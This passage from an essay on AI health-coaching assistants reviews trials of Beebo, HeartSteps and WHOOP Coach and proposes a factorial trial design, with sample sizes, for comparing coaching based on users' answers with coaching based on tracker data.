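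People with Beebo spent more than five times as long in the app as people without it. More time in the app is not a benefit in itself, especially when the aim is to get people away from their phones. In interviews, people in both groups mostly credited the plans, the garden and the notifications with keeping them on track. One Beebo user said of exercise, "if I don't schedule a date and time, it doesn't happen."

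Earlier chatbots give some reason to expect that a larger trial could find an effect on behaviour. Jörke and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which chatbots, mostly built before language models, had a small to moderate effect on physical activity. Those programs chose replies from prepared lists, so they could help people without understanding much about them. Their success is evidence that coaching can work through conversation, but weaker evidence that learning a user's values makes it work.

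Companies already sell coaches that combine conversation with behavioural data. One is WHOOP Coach, a language-model coach from the maker of the WHOOP wearable tracker. Jörke and colleagues count it among products that mainly answer health questions or draw insights from data, and that aren't designed to find out about a user's circumstances. *Bloom* describes later research in which users had to give WHOOP Coach enough context before it could tell them anything useful. They complained most often about generic, impersonal replies and too much emphasis on performance. For example, if a tracker records that a new parent slept badly and the parent doesn't mention the baby, the coach may suggest an earlier bedtime.

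### How to compare asking with tracking

None of these trials compares asking with tracking while keeping everything else the same. HeartSteps tested suggestions against silence, the diabetes trial tested a whole app against human coaches, and Bloom's two versions both tracked activity. A direct comparison would need four versions of one assistant:

| | Uses tracking data | Ignores tracking data |
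| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses answers | Support based on both | Support based on answers |
| Ignores answers | Support based on tracking | Standard support |

Every participant would wear the same tracker and answer the same questions, so the groups would differ only in how the assistant used the information, not in how much they had thought about their goals or looked at their step counts. All versions would use the same language model and send the same number of messages. To avoid misleading participants, the researchers could tell them in advance that some versions would not use all of the information.

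This design would measure how useful the information is, but not the full burden of collecting it. If the questions annoy people, they would annoy all four groups equally. To measure that burden, the researchers could add one group that answered no questions and another that wore no tracker.

The choice of outcome could decide which assistant does better. Counting steps favours an assistant that learns from step counts, while asking users whether the support suits them favours one that learns from their answers. It would be fairer for a human interviewer to record each participant's goal before the trial, without showing the notes to the assistant. For John, success might mean two swims a week, which the researchers could check against pool entries. They would repeat the interview every month to find out whether his goal had changed and why.

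Those interviews would also test the fifth premise of Chen and colleagues, that conversation lets users report changes the assistant can't see. Some participants would fall ill, change jobs or lose interest in their original goal during the trial. The researchers could measure how long each version took to adjust its support after such a change. If the premise is right, the versions that use participants' answers should adjust sooner.

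The trial would need roughly 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Each source would be used for about 390 of them and not for the rest. Because each person takes part in both comparisons, the same 780 would be enough to test whether using answers helps and whether using tracking data helps. Testing whether the combined effect of the two sources exceeds the sum of their separate effects would take about four times as many people, for an effect of the same size. The trial should also last at least several months, since the effect of HeartSteps' suggestions shrank within six weeks.

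A micro-randomised trial would be cheaper. After each missed workout, the assistant could decide at random whether to ask for a reason, and researchers could compare how active people were over the next few days. This would be a good test of when to ask, but it would measure the value of the answers poorly, because a single answer can improve the assistant's suggestions for months, including in weeks when it asks nothing.
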